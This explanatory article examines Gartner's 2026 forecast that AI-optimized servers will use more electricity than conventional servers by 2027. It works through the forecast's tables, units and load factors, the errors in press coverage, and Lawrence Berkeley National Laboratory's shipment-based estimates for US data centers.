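# Gartner's 2026 forecast that AI servers will use more electricity than conventional servers by 2027

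## What Gartner forecast and what its figures measure

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers for storing data and running software for users elsewhere. Electricity powers the computers and the equipment that cools them and keeps their power supply steady. For decades, most of these computers did ordinary work such as hosting websites, databases and business software. In the past few years, companies have added large numbers of computers built for artificial intelligence, each of which uses far more electricity. Several organizations now forecast the whole industry's electricity use.

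Gartner (2026) published its forecast on 10 June 2026 in a press release titled *Gartner Says Data Center Electricity Consumption to Grow 26% in 2026*. Gartner expects the world's data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025. It also expects the servers it calls "AI-optimized" to use more electricity than conventional servers in 2027.

Gartner is an American research company, listed on the New York Stock Exchange, that sells forecasts, advice and conference tickets. It describes its clients as senior executives and technology providers, so it serves both companies that buy computing equipment and companies that sell it. It says it has more than 2,500 business and technology experts. The press release also advertises Gartner's services, listing the dates of three forthcoming conferences near the end. In it, Gartner analyst Linglan Wang advises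 managers who run their companies' computer systems to improve efficiency, secure access to the grid, and invest in better cooling.

### Servers, accelerators and units of electricity

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. A conventional server does its calculations on a central processing unit (CPU), a chip that can handle almost any kind of task but only a limited number at once. AI software mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions over very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip with thousands of small calculating units that do this arithmetic in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Another is the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one type of work, such as Google's TPU. A server with accelerators still contains a CPU, memory and usually fans, which all add to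 its electricity use.

Gartner gives its forecast in gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate of electricity use, and terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure the total used over a period. A one-kilowatt heater left on for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, and a terawatt-hour is a billion of those. A constant demand of 1 GW over a year, which has 8,760 hours, adds up to 8.76 TWh. Gartner's press release uses the word "power" for both measures, writing "power consumption" for terawatt-hours and "power demand" for gigawatts, so the units show more reliably than the wording which one it means.

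Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. At a PUE of 1.5, for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, the facility uses another half kilowatt-hour for cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and so on. Computing equipment includes storage and network hardware as well as servers, which matters for reading Gartner's table.

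### The forecast

Gartner divides the world's data center electricity use into three parts. The table gives the amounts in TWh first, then their growth from the previous year.

| Segment | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 | 83.6% | 84.2% | 47.8% |
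| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 | 10.5% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| All data centers | 447 | 565 | 702 | 15.5% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

The parts for 2027 add up to 701 rather than 702 because of rounding. The 2025 figures are also estimates, since nobody meters all the world's data centers, and Gartner does not present the 447 TWh as a measurement.

Gartner's total for data center electricity use rises by 255 TWh between 2025 and 2027. AI-optimized servers account for 163 TWh of that increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 84 TWh, and conventional servers for only 7 TWh. Working back from the growth rates gives 2024 figures of about 52 TWh for AI-optimized servers and 387 TWh for all data centers. Morgan (2026) arrives at the same 2024 total in *More Power To You*, an article for the trade publication The Next Platform.

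The release gives only two figures for 2030, consumption of "over 1,200TWh" and power demand of 290 GW. It gives no figures for 2028 or 2029 and doesn't divide the 2030 total by type of server. Consumption would have to grow about 20% a year to go from 702 TWh in 2027 to 1,200 TWh in 2030, somewhat slower than Gartner expects for 2026 and 2027.

### Which machines count as AI-optimized

Gartner's release does not define "AI-optimized server". The closest description Gartner has published is of a related product, AI-optimized cloud infrastructure, which is computing capacity that customers rent over the internet. Gartner (2025) described that market as spending on high-performance resources designed for large-scale AI processing, such as GPUs, ASICs and other AI accelerators. If the same description applies to servers, the term "AI-optimized server" mostly refers to servers that contain accelerators.

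Prices support the same conclusion. In the public summary of Gartner's *Forecast Analysis*, O'Connell (2025) expected sales of 3.7 million servers of this type in 2029, for a total of $461 billion. That is roughly $125,000 per server, which makes sense for a machine full of accelerators but would be very high for an ordinary one.

So the category seems to depend on the hardware rather than the workload. Electricity used to run an AI model on a conventional server would count toward the conventional total, while a server bought for AI but used for weather simulation would presumably still count as an AI server. The 175 TWh for 2026 is therefore an estimate of the electricity that AI servers use, which is close to, but not the same as, the electricity that AI uses.

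The electricity estimate also covers the installed base, meaning every server running during the year, whenever it was bought. Spending figures cover only new purchases. According to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscalers to spend a trillion dollars on AI optimised hardware*, Gartner expected buyers to spend $202 billion on AI-optimized servers in 2025, more than twice what they would spend on traditional ones. Yet in Gartner's electricity table for that year, AI-optimized servers use only half as much as conventional servers. This is because companies had been filling data centers with conventional servers for many years before 2025, and those machines were still running. AI servers also cost much more apiece, so the same sum buys fewer of them.

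The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections, has two categories that readers can easily mistake for Gartner's. Its "accelerated servers" are servers with accelerators. This category appears close to Gartner's "AI servers," but without Gartner's definition, outsiders cannot check whether the two cover the same machines. The IEA's other category, "AI-focused data centers," covers whole facilities devoted mainly to AI, whereas Gartner's covers servers.

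A count of the electricity used by AI-focused data centers could be higher or lower than Gartner's figure for AI servers, depending on how many AI servers sit in other data centers. Suppose a large AI site uses 1 TWh a year, with 0.6 TWh going to AI servers, 0.1 TWh to conventional servers, and 0.3 TWh to cooling and everything else. Gartner's AI line would include only the 0.6 TWh, while the facility count would include the full 1 TWh. If a bank installs a few racks of AI servers in its existing data center, Gartner's AI line would include their electricity, but the facility count would not.

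### What "cooling and other infrastructure" contains

Data centers also contain storage systems and network switches, but Gartner's table has no separate line for either. Because the table's three lines add up to "all data center power consumption", this equipment must be in one of the server lines or in the infrastructure line, unless Gartner left it out.

Networking equipment most likely falls under the infrastructure line. In a May 2026 forecast of AI spending, Gartner (2026) listed "AI network fabric", the equipment that links AI servers together, separately from AI-optimized servers. Morgan takes the infrastructure line to be the rest of the equipment in the data center. An earlier version of the electricity forecast, from November 2025, used the phrase "supporting infrastructure" (Gartner, 2025), which is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it. Storage is harder to place,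 because many storage systems are servers full of disks, and Gartner could have counted those as conventional servers.

Any estimate of efficiency from these figures depends on whether the infrastructure line includes computing equipment. Dividing the 2026 total of 565 TWh by the 370 TWh for the two server lines gives 1.53, which is the global PUE in Gartner's numbers only if the infrastructure line includes no such equipment. If storage and networking used 40 TWh of the 195 TWh in that line (a figure chosen purely for illustration), computing equipment would use 410 TWh and the PUE would be 1.38. The ratio of 1.53 is thus an upper limit on the PUE in Gartner's numbers, provided the total covers all the equipment. The ratio falls only slightly, from 1.55 in 2025 to 1.53 in both 2026 and 2027.

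Gartner also does not divide its infrastructure figure between AI and conventional servers. Its estimate that AI-optimized servers will use 31% of data center electricity in 2026 covers only the servers, not the cooling they need. Dividing the 195 TWh for infrastructure in proportion to server use would add 92 TWh to AI-optimized servers, bringing them to about 267 TWh, or 47% of the total. This method is crude because AI servers produce more heat per rack and often have different cooling systems, but AI hardware's share would still be much higher with cooling included.

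It is also unclear which facilities the forecast covers. Morgan estimates that the world has between 11,500 and 12,000 very large data centers and about 7 million smaller ones, many of them little more than closets in company offices. His best guess is that the large ones use about 75% of the electricity. If he is right, and if Gartner includes the small ones, they would use around 140 TWh of its 565 TWh. Gartner doesn't say in its release whether it includes them. It also doesn't mention the warehouses of specialized computers used to mine cryptocurrency, which some forecasters count and others leave out.

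### Why 132 GW and 565 TWh are both possible

Gartner puts worldwide data center power demand at 104 GW in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. It forecasts that data centers will use 565 TWh of electricity in 2026, which is an average of 64.5 GW, or 49% of the 132 GW it gives for that year.

The likely explanation is that the gigawatt figure measures capacity, the most that data centers could draw, while the terawatt-hours measure what they actually use. Gartner does not say this explicitly. The best evidence is in the Australian edition of the release, where Gartner (2026) refers clients to a document titled *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption, Worldwide, 2024-2030, 1Q26*. Morgan also treats the gigawatts as power allocated to data centers.

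The load factor is the average power drawn divided by the capacity provided. *AI drives data centre power demand surge in Australia* (Tarre, 2026) reports Gartner's Australian figures, which allow a second calculation.

| | Electricity use (TWh) | Average power (GW) | Gartner's "power demand" (GW) | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 447 | 51.0 | 104 | 49% |
| World, 2026 | 565 | 64.5 | 132 | 49% |
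| World, 2030 | over 1,200 | over 137 | 290 | at least 47% |
| Australia, 2025 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Australia, 2026 | 6.2 | 0.71 | almost 1.5 | about 47% |
| Australia, 2030 | 15.7 | 1.79 | almost 3.8 | about 47% |

The load factors are nearly the same for a small market and for the whole world, in both 2025 and 2030. Those of real data centers vary considerably more. The similarity suggests that Gartner calculates one series from the other using a roughly fixed ratio, or bases both on the same assumptions. If so, the gigawatt figures are not an independent check on the terawatt-hour figures, because an error in one would carry over into the other.

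Several ordinary margins multiply to produce a load factor of about half. An operator has to secure enough power for the site's busiest moment, including a hot afternoon when the cooling works hardest. A new building takes months or years to fill with servers. Engineers often plan around a server's rated power, the most it can draw according to its maker, which working servers seldom reach. Demand for computing also rises and falls through the day. In an invented example with no extreme values, a site has filled 80% of its capacity with servers, the servers at their busiest draw 80% of their rated power, and their average draw is 75% of that peak. The site's load factor is then 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 48%.

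Timing may also explain part of the gap. If Gartner counts capacity at the end of each year, some of the 132 GW will have come into service late in 2026 and used little electricity that year. Using the midpoint between the 2025 and 2026 figures, 118 GW, raises the load factor to 55%.

It is also unclear whether Gartner's gigawatts cover entire data center sites, including cooling, or only the computing equipment, since developers quote capacity both ways. The 49% load factor assumes entire sites. If the gigawatts cover only computing equipment, they should be compared with the electricity that equipment uses. The two server lines total 370 TWh in 2026, an average of 42 GW, which would give a load factor of 32%, or a little higher with storage and networking included. The distinction matters to anyone using Gartner's gigawatts to plan power stations or grid connections.

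### What remains behind the paywall

Gartner has made public the three-year table, the two figures for 2030, the gigawatt figures for 2025 and 2026, and a few national numbers, such as Australia's. The method is in the document for clients. That document's label, "1Q26", suggests it dates from the first quarter of 2026, in which case some of the information behind the forecast was already a few months old in June.

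An obvious way to make such a forecast is to estimate how many servers of each type are running, multiply by the average power each one draws and the hours in a year, and add a share for cooling and other equipment. Gartner already forecasts server sales, so it is well placed to use this method, but it has not made public whether it does. It also has not published the inputs that would determine the result: the number of servers in the installed base, the power it assumes for each, their utilization (the average computing load as a share of the maximum), how soon owners retire old machines, and the PUE. Gartner gave single figures without ranges, so readers cannot tell how confident its analysts are in the 258 TWh forecast for AI-optimized servers in 2027, on which the claim that they will overtake conventional servers depends.

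It is also unclear whether the 2030 figure allows for limits on electricity supply. Gartner calls the 1,200 TWh "consumption", but in the same sentence warns that grid supply will be insufficient for future data center construction. The figure may be what operators would use if they could get enough electricity, in which case actual consumption will be lower. Or Gartner may have already reduced it to account for the shortage. *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*, a Tom's Hardware article of 9 July 2026, supports the second reading. It reports that the forecast accounts for parts shortages, delayed and cancelled projects, and geopolitical disruption, including conflict involving Iran. The June release mentions none of these factors.

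### Figures known only through the press

The Tom's Hardware article, and TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* a day later, gave some readers the impression that Gartner had issued a new forecast in July. Gartner appears to have issued no separate release that month, and the worldwide totals and the quotation from Wang date from 10 June. TechRadar had already covered Gartner's warning about power on 15 June, in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). Its July article amounts to a copy of the Tom's Hardware report, which it credits, and both print Wang's title as "Direct Analyst" where Gartner has "Director Analyst".

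Tom's Hardware adds numbers that are not in the release. It puts data center electricity use in the United States at about 204 TWh in 2026, or 36% of the world total, with "dedicated AI data centers" using roughly 68 TWh of that. It also says AI-optimized servers will use close to half of all data center electricity by 2030. The 2030 share could plausibly be Gartner's, since the firm's November 2025 forecast put it at 44%. The American numbers may come from Gartner's paid research, which covers individual countries, but Tom's Hardware does not say where it got them.

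The 68 TWh figure calls for particular caution because it refers to data centers, while Gartner's own categories refer to servers. It is also a third of the American total, a smaller share than the 35.7% that Gartner gives for AI-optimized servers in Australia. The largest AI companies have concentrated their building in the United States, so a smaller American share would be odd if the two figures measured the same thing.

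Some press coverage of the forecast is wrong. Tom's Hardware attributes all 195 TWh in the infrastructure line to cooling. It also describes the gigawatts as capacity that companies have yet to build and connect, which cannot be true of the 104 GW for 2025, a year that was already over. TechRadar says in its opening summary that AI data centers use 36% of American data center electricity, apparently confusing the AI share with the American share of the world total. Its headline compares AI servers with "every conventional data center", but Gartner compares them with conventional servers, which in its table use about a third of all data center electricity in 2026.

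## When AI servers overtake conventional servers, and how sure the crossing is

In a table in *Data Center Electricity Consumption to Grow 26% in 2026* (2026), Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 258 TWh in 2027, 58 TWh (29%) more than the 200 TWh it forecasts for conventional servers.

### Three readings of the claim

Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, far less than the 443 TWh it expects for conventional servers, cooling and other infrastructure combined. Some headlines about the forecast could lead readers to conclude the opposite. Even for 2030, Gartner's *Electricity Demand for Data Centers to Grow 16% in 2025* (2025) put AI servers' share of data center electricity at 44%.

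Gartner's table doesn't show whether AI data centers will use more electricity than conventional data centers, because it covers servers rather than whole facilities.

The headline in Tom's Hardware compares AI servers with "all conventional data center hardware combined", which could easily include storage, networks and cooling. The article itself correctly says that AI servers will overtake conventional servers. TechRadar rewrote that article and changed the comparison from servers to data centers, with "AI-optimized data centers" passing conventional ones at 258 TWh.

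TechRadar's summary says AI accounts for 36% of American use, but that figure is the American share of world use. The text below the summary puts AI's share at one third. The summary also says that world consumption "has risen by 26% since 2025", as if the rise forecast for all of 2026 had already happened by July.

### When the crossing happens

Gartner's overview puts the crossing "in 2027", while the text of the release says "by 2027". The difference matters because the table gives annual totals, and AI servers could overtake conventional ones partway through a year but still use less electricity over the full year.

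A simple way to estimate the crossing date is to treat each annual total as the rate of use in the middle of that year. In mid-2026, AI servers then use electricity at a rate of 175 TWh a year, 20 TWh less than the 195 TWh for conventional servers. By mid-2027, they use 58 TWh a year more. If the difference changes steadily, AI servers overtake conventional servers about a quarter of the way through those twelve months, in early October 2026. If use instead grows by a steady percentage, the crossing comes later that month.

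By Gartner's numbers, AI servers have probably been using more electricity than conventional servers since about October 2026. The first twelve-month period in which they use more in total ends around the start of April 2027, and the first calendar year is 2027. Nobody can confirm these dates to the month, because no one meters the two groups separately worldwide.

### How wrong the forecast could be

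If the 2026 figures are right and conventional servers use 200 TWh in 2027, AI servers need to grow by only 14% to match them. That is less than a third of the growth Gartner expects, which is 48%, or 83 TWh.

Much of the growth needed for 2027 should already be in place when the year begins. A server switched on in October 2026 runs for three months of that year but for all of 2027. AI servers' electricity use rises by 80 TWh between 2025 and 2026, and at that pace their annual rate of use would reach about 215 TWh by the end of December 2026. Even if companies installed no more AI servers after that, the existing ones would use more than 200 TWh in 2027 if they stayed equally busy.

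A drop in new orders is therefore unlikely to prevent the crossing in 2027. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the research firm IDC, does show that shipments of servers with GPUs fell 10.8% from a year earlier. However, the average price of these servers rose 44%, and revenue from servers with other accelerators more than tripled. IDC attributes the price rises mainly to memory costs and scarce components, but buyers are also choosing larger configurations, so the number of machines shipped is a poor guide to how much computing hardware, or electrical load, companies are adding.

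An error in the 2026 level would affect the forecast more. Suppose AI servers use 140 TWh in 2026, 20% less than Gartner's figure. This could happen if Gartner overestimates an AI server's average power draw, or if the 2025 figure of 95 TWh is right but use grows by 47% in 2026 rather than 84%. At Gartner's growth rate for 2027, AI servers would then use about 207 TWh, only just more than conventional servers. The table shows how much AI servers' use would have to grow in 2027 to match that of conventional servers, starting from either 2026 figure, and with conventional servers' use growing faster than Gartner expects.

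| Growth of conventional servers | Their use in 2027 (TWh) | AI growth needed from 175 TWh | AI growth needed from 140 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% in 2027, as Gartner expects | 200 | 14% | 43% |
| 5% in 2027 | 205 | 17% | 46% |
| 10% in 2027 | 215 | 23% | 53% |
| 10% in both 2026 and 2027 | 234 | 33% | 67% |

Growth of 48% in 2027 would put AI servers ahead of conventional servers in every row if Gartner's 2026 figure for AI servers is right. With the lower figure, AI servers would still be behind in 2027 if conventional servers grew by more than about 6%, though the delay could be short. In the bottom row, AI servers would use 207 TWh in 2027 and conventional servers 234 TWh. AI servers would then lead in 2028 if they grew by 30% that year and conventional servers grew by another 10%.

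Each terawatt-hour (TWh) wrongly counted under AI servers instead of conventional servers widens the gap between them by two, so correcting an error of 29 TWh would eliminate the AI servers' lead in 2027. Without Gartner's definition of an AI server, outsiders cannot estimate how many machines could fall into either category.

Gartner's expectations for 2027 also appear to have changed since November 2025, when it expected AI servers to use 93 TWh in 2025 and 432 TWh in 2030. It gave no figure for 2027, but constant growth of about 36% a year would give 172 TWh in 2027 and 234 TWh in 2028. On that path, 2028 would be the first full year in which AI servers use more electricity than conventional servers, though faster growth in the early years would bring the date forward. Gartner's estimate for 2025 barely changed between November and June, so the earlier crossing in the June forecast comes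 from changed expectations about growth.

A year before that, Gartner's *Power Shortages Will Restrict 40% of AI Data Centers By 2027* (2024) gave a much higher figure, estimating that data centers would need 500 TWh a year by 2027 to run "incremental AI-optimized servers", 2.6 times the 2023 level. This implies about 192 TWh in 2023, almost four times the 52 TWh that the June 2026 table implies for AI servers in 2024. Either the older figure measured something broader or Gartner has since cut its estimates heavily.

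### Adding cooling and other infrastructure

The crossing compares only the electricity that servers use. Dividing infrastructure electricity between the two groups in proportion to their server use gives AI servers a total of 395 TWh in 2027, against 306 TWh for conventional servers. The date of the crossing stays the same because the added infrastructure raises both groups' figures by the same percentage. Counted this way, AI's share of all data center electricity rises from 47% in 2026 to 56% in 2027, so the claim that AI uses more than everything else becomes true for 2027.

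AI servers may need less energy for cooling and other overhead per kilowatt-hour they use, because many are in large new buildings with modern cooling. Gartner doesn't publish a separate overhead figure for AI sites, so the lower ratios in this table are assumptions.

| AI overhead per kilowatt-hour, relative to conventional | AI, 2026 (TWh) | Conventional, 2026 (TWh) | AI, 2027 (TWh) | Conventional, 2027 (TWh) |
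|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 267 | 298 | 395 | 306 |
| Three-quarters | 253 | 312 | 377 | 324 |
| Half | 235 | 330 | 353 | 348 |

If AI servers have three-quarters of the overhead of conventional servers, their rate of electricity use overtakes that of conventional servers around the start of January 2027 instead of in October 2026. If they have half the overhead, this happens around June 2027, and AI servers use only 5 TWh more than conventional servers over the full year. If they have less than about 48% of the overhead, AI servers do not use more electricity than conventional servers over 2027 as a whole.

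The error could also understate AI's share. The infrastructure line probably includes network equipment, and AI servers need a lot of it to work together on one task. If their overhead were about 40% higher than that of conventional servers, AI servers would already account for more of the 2026 total than conventional servers.

### Why conventional servers' use is nearly flat

Gartner doesn't explain in the release why conventional servers' electricity use grows slowly even though companies keep buying these servers and giving them more work.

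Replacement is probably part of the explanation. When an owner swaps an old server for one that does the same work with less electricity, total use falls. In a forecast from February 2024, O'Connell expected hyperscalers to replace 20% of their general-purpose servers that year, a pace that would renew the whole fleet in five years. If the new machines needed a hypothetical 40% less electricity for the same work, replacing a fifth of the fleet would cut its use by 8%, and the owner could take on almost 9% more work without using more electricity than before. However, TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, says demand from AI services is leading companies to buy general-purpose servers for expansion as well as replacement.

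Consolidation has a similar effect. Many servers in small company data centers do little work but draw a lot of power while idle. Virtualization lets one physical server do the work of several, so owners can switch some off. Morgan credits virtualization, more efficient servers and the recession after 2008 with keeping data centers below 2% of world electricity use, when forecasts had pointed to nearly 4%. He says small data centers are still consolidating but gives no numbers. The evidence is therefore mostly historical, and owners can't repeat the largest savings on servers they have already virtualized.

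The evidence that spending shifted to AI is stronger, at least until 2025. O'Connell estimated that spending on servers rose 9.5% in 2023 while shipments fell 14.5%, as buyers chose fewer, more expensive machines. He expected AI-optimized servers to take close to 60% of hyperscalers' server spending in 2024. He also blamed the uncertain economy for weak spending by other companies, so AI was not the only cause of the drop in shipments. Fewer conventional servers entered data centers in those years, which helps explain why conventional servers' electricity use grew by only 0.9% in 2025.

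AI spending no longer appears to be displacing conventional servers in budgets. The growth rates that Stolarski and colleagues report imply that servers without accelerators took about 30% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 31% a year later. Shipments of these servers rose 16.7%. AI spending is still growing very quickly, and IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) raised the forecast for the year to $497 billion.

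AI now increases demand for conventional servers too. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often by running other software, and much of that software runs on ordinary CPUs. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reports that large cloud companies have shifted their orders toward general-purpose servers for this reason. Lee and Li's DIGITIMES article, *AI demand spillover lifts 2026 general-purpose server shipments 10%*, describes these servers as a key source of growth for suppliers. IDC also raised its forecasts for servers without accelerators in October (*Servers Market Insights*, 2026). AMD (2026), which sells data center CPUs and so has an interest in a high forecast, expects the market for them to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030.

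Shortages have held back some of this demand. TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) reports that suppliers give AI servers priority and that buyers of general-purpose servers wait nearly a year for CPUs and circuit boards. TrendForce therefore lowered its forecast for 2026 growth in total server shipments from almost 20% to about 13%. It expects the unmet demand to carry over into 2027, when Gartner forecasts that AI servers will overtake conventional servers in electricity use.

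Electricity use grows more slowly than shipments because owners also retire old machines. Suppose owners have bought 100 conventional servers a year for five years and retire each one after five years, so that 500 are running. If purchases rise by 16.7% in each of the next two years, the number of running servers grows by 3% in the first year and 7% in the second. If average power per server stayed the same, conventional servers' electricity use would rise from 193 TWh in 2025 to about 213 TWh in 2027, well below Gartner's 258 TWh for AI servers.

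Owners may keep old servers past their scheduled retirement, because the average price of a server without an accelerator rose by a third in the year to mid-2026. DIGITIMES reports that traditional companies have begun replacing their old servers, but gives no figure for how many they switch off. If owners retired only half the servers due for replacement in those two years, the installed base would grow by 31% and conventional servers would use about 252 TWh in 2027, only 6 TWh less than AI servers.

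## Estimates built from server shipments

Gartner keeps its method private, but other researchers explain in detail how they estimate electricity use from server shipments. The most open of these estimates comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a government-funded research center in California. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030.

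LBNL's method has influenced much of the field. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* treats LBNL as one of three core sources on American data center energy use. In 2022, Mytton reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and found only two reliable sources, LBNL and the German institute Borderstep. The IEA, another of his core sources, extends LBNL's method to the whole world, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

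### From shipments to running servers

Smith and colleagues bought shipment data from IDC, whose forecasts run to 2029, and extended the trend by a year. In their projection, American shipments rise from 5.9 million servers in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030.

IDC counts accelerators by the chip, so estimating the number of AI servers takes an extra step. Its data show just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024, of which 73% were GPUs and 27% were ASICs, or custom chips. The total is projected to reach 19 million in 2030. Smith and colleagues use data from Omdia, another research firm, to divide the GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight. They assume that a server with custom chips holds six on average before 2026 and five afterwards. Nvidia also sells whole racks, such as the NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in 18 units, and the researchers count each unit as one server with four GPUs.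 By this count, the United States received over 1.5 million servers with accelerators in 2024 and will receive 4.4 million in 2030.

Smith and colleagues also count some servers without accelerators as AI servers. Like many conventional servers, these have two CPUs, but they have more memory and faster networking, and they run smaller AI models. Gartner may count such machines as conventional.

The researchers then estimate how many servers are running. Each year they add new shipments to the installed base and remove the servers that have reached the end of an assumed lifetime, which is 5.7 years for conventional servers and 5 years for those with accelerators. The accelerated servers running at the end of 2030 are therefore those shipped from 2026 to 2030. Shortening their assumed lifetime to four years removes the 2026 shipments and lowers the number of AI servers from nearly 19 million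 to 16 million.

The evidence on how long accelerators last is contradictory. Smith and colleagues cite one press report in which an unnamed Google architect says GPUs last one to three years, and another in which Google says its eight-year-old chips are still fully in use. The five-year lifetime they use matches the typical lifetimes that IDC and Omdia report for servers in use today.

In 2024 the installed base was 30.9 million servers, including 4.2 million with accelerators. The 29.6 million conventional servers projected for 2030 still outnumber AI servers, but each uses far less electricity.

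### From rated power to average power

A server's rated power is roughly the sum of the maximum power each component can draw. Smith and colleagues take this figure from Nvidia's published specifications and from Omdia's estimates for servers with AMD, Amazon and Google chips. For high-end GPUs that Nvidia has yet to ship, they use the power of a current model, the B300. IDC counts future chips in "B300 equivalents" because factories can produce only a limited area of finished silicon and power use grows with that area.

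Multiplying rated power by the hours in a year would greatly overstate electricity use, so the researchers use three further numbers.

Operating power is what a server draws when it is working hard. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* sets it at 70% of rated power for AI servers. Laboratory tests of demanding AI jobs gave a slightly higher share, which LBNL lowered because many commercial jobs are less demanding.

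Idle power is the power a server draws when it is on but has no work. Smith and colleagues set it at 20% of rated power, close to the 18% that another national laboratory measured on one server.

The researchers set utilization, the average computing load, at 80% for servers that train AI models, since training keeps the chips busy for days or weeks. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, they assume utilization rises to only 20% by 2030. Companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many are mostly idle the rest of the time.

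The formula combines the three numbers:

Average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). The table shows its average power for inference with idle power and utilization both at 20%, and with both at 30%.

| | Both at 20% | Both at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power (70% of rated) | 7.14 kW | 7.14 kW |
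| Idle power | 2.04 kW | 3.06 kW |
| Operating power × utilization | 1.43 kW | 2.14 kW |
| Idle power × (1 − utilization) | 1.63 kW | 2.14 kW |
| Average power | 3.06 kW | 4.28 kW |
| Electricity per year | 26,800 kWh | 37,500 kWh |

The same server uses 40% more electricity in the second column than in the first. Raising idle power alone would add 27%, and raising utilization alone would add 17%. Idle power has the larger effect because a lightly used server is idle most of the time, and idling accounts for more than half of its electricity use in the first column. If the same server trained models at 80% utilization, it would average 6.12 kW, twice as much as in the first column.

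For the whole fleet, Smith and colleagues assume that training accounts for 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and 20% in 2030. Average utilization in 2030 is then 32%, and the formula puts average power at 36% of rated power. With the higher inference assumptions, it gives 46%, which is 28% more. Smith and colleagues report the same 28% difference, which suggests that they kept the 2024 figure of 70% for operating power.

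### Storage, networking and cooling

For storage, the researchers multiply the number of drives by the power each uses, about 6 watts for a hard disk and 11 for a flash drive. For networking, they count ports on ordinary switches and add 700 watts for each special switch that links AI servers together. These assumptions date from 2024, but Smith and colleagues kept them because Omdia's more recent estimates divide power among servers, storage and networking in similar proportions.

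They then multiply the electricity use of this equipment by the facility's PUE. LBNL calculated PUE from physical models of nine kinds of cooling system, running more than a million simulations with weather records from across the country. For facilities with AI equipment, PUE is 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030. Those facilities often use liquid cooling, which uses less electricity than air cooling. The average for all American data centers is higher, but it falls from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030.

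At a PUE of 1.14, the H100 server in the table's first column accounts for about 30,600 kWh a year, including cooling and other overhead.

### The results and how far they could move

The 192 TWh for 2024 was 4.7% of American electricity use. Smith and colleagues expect use to grow 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. The 2025 figure is partly a projection, since most of their shipment data end in September of that year. They project 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of the country's expected electricity use.

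S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) provides some outside support for the growth rate. It puts the growth in grid power supplied to large American data centers at 25% in 2025. That figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which LBNL leaves out, and is based on power in gigawatts rather than electricity used over the year.

Smith and colleagues test their 2030 result by changing one assumption at a time. They also recalculate it with all the low values together and with all the high values together.

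| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization at 30% | 782 | +20.6% |
| All low values | Also 75% utilization in training | 521 | −19.6% |
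| All high values | Also 85% utilization in training and a lifetime of 5.5 years | 843 | +29.9% |

How companies use their servers for inference affects the result more than how many servers they buy. The High Inference Energy case adds 133 TWh with no additional servers. The two combined cases are stress tests, and Smith and colleagues consider it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction.

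The cases vary only the figures for AI servers. The figures for conventional servers, storage, networking and PUE stay the same, so the range of 521 to 843 TWh does not account for errors in them.

The PUE figures may contain an error. In 2030, AI servers use about 357 TWh and all other computing equipment about 120 TWh. If AI servers have the PUE of 1.136 that LBNL calculated, the other equipment would need a PUE of about 2 for the national average to be 1.36. But the average was 1.55 in 2018, when almost all servers were conventional. If the other equipment had a PUE of 1.55, the 2030 total would be about 592 TWh, 9% lower. Smith and colleagues do not explain the difference.

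### When AI servers overtook conventional servers in the United States

By 2030, AI servers are projected to use 84% of the electricity consumed by American servers and 55% of the electricity consumed by American data centers. In November 2025, Gartner expected AI servers to use 44% of data center electricity worldwide in 2030.

Smith and colleagues do not give the year in which AI servers overtake conventional ones, but their figures narrow it down. The 2030 shares imply about 68 TWh for conventional servers and, if networking keeps its 2024 share of 4.5%, about 23 TWh for storage. Both probably use less before 2030, since the number of conventional servers and the electricity used for storage are growing. The table holds both at their 2030 levels in every year, which gives a cautious minimum for AI servers' electricity use. It also assumes that PUE falls steadily between 2024 and 2030.

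| Year | All data centers (TWh) | Conventional servers, at most (TWh) | AI servers, at least (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 192 | 68 | 33 |
| 2025 | 234 | 68 | 62 |
| 2026 | 302 | 68 | 108 |

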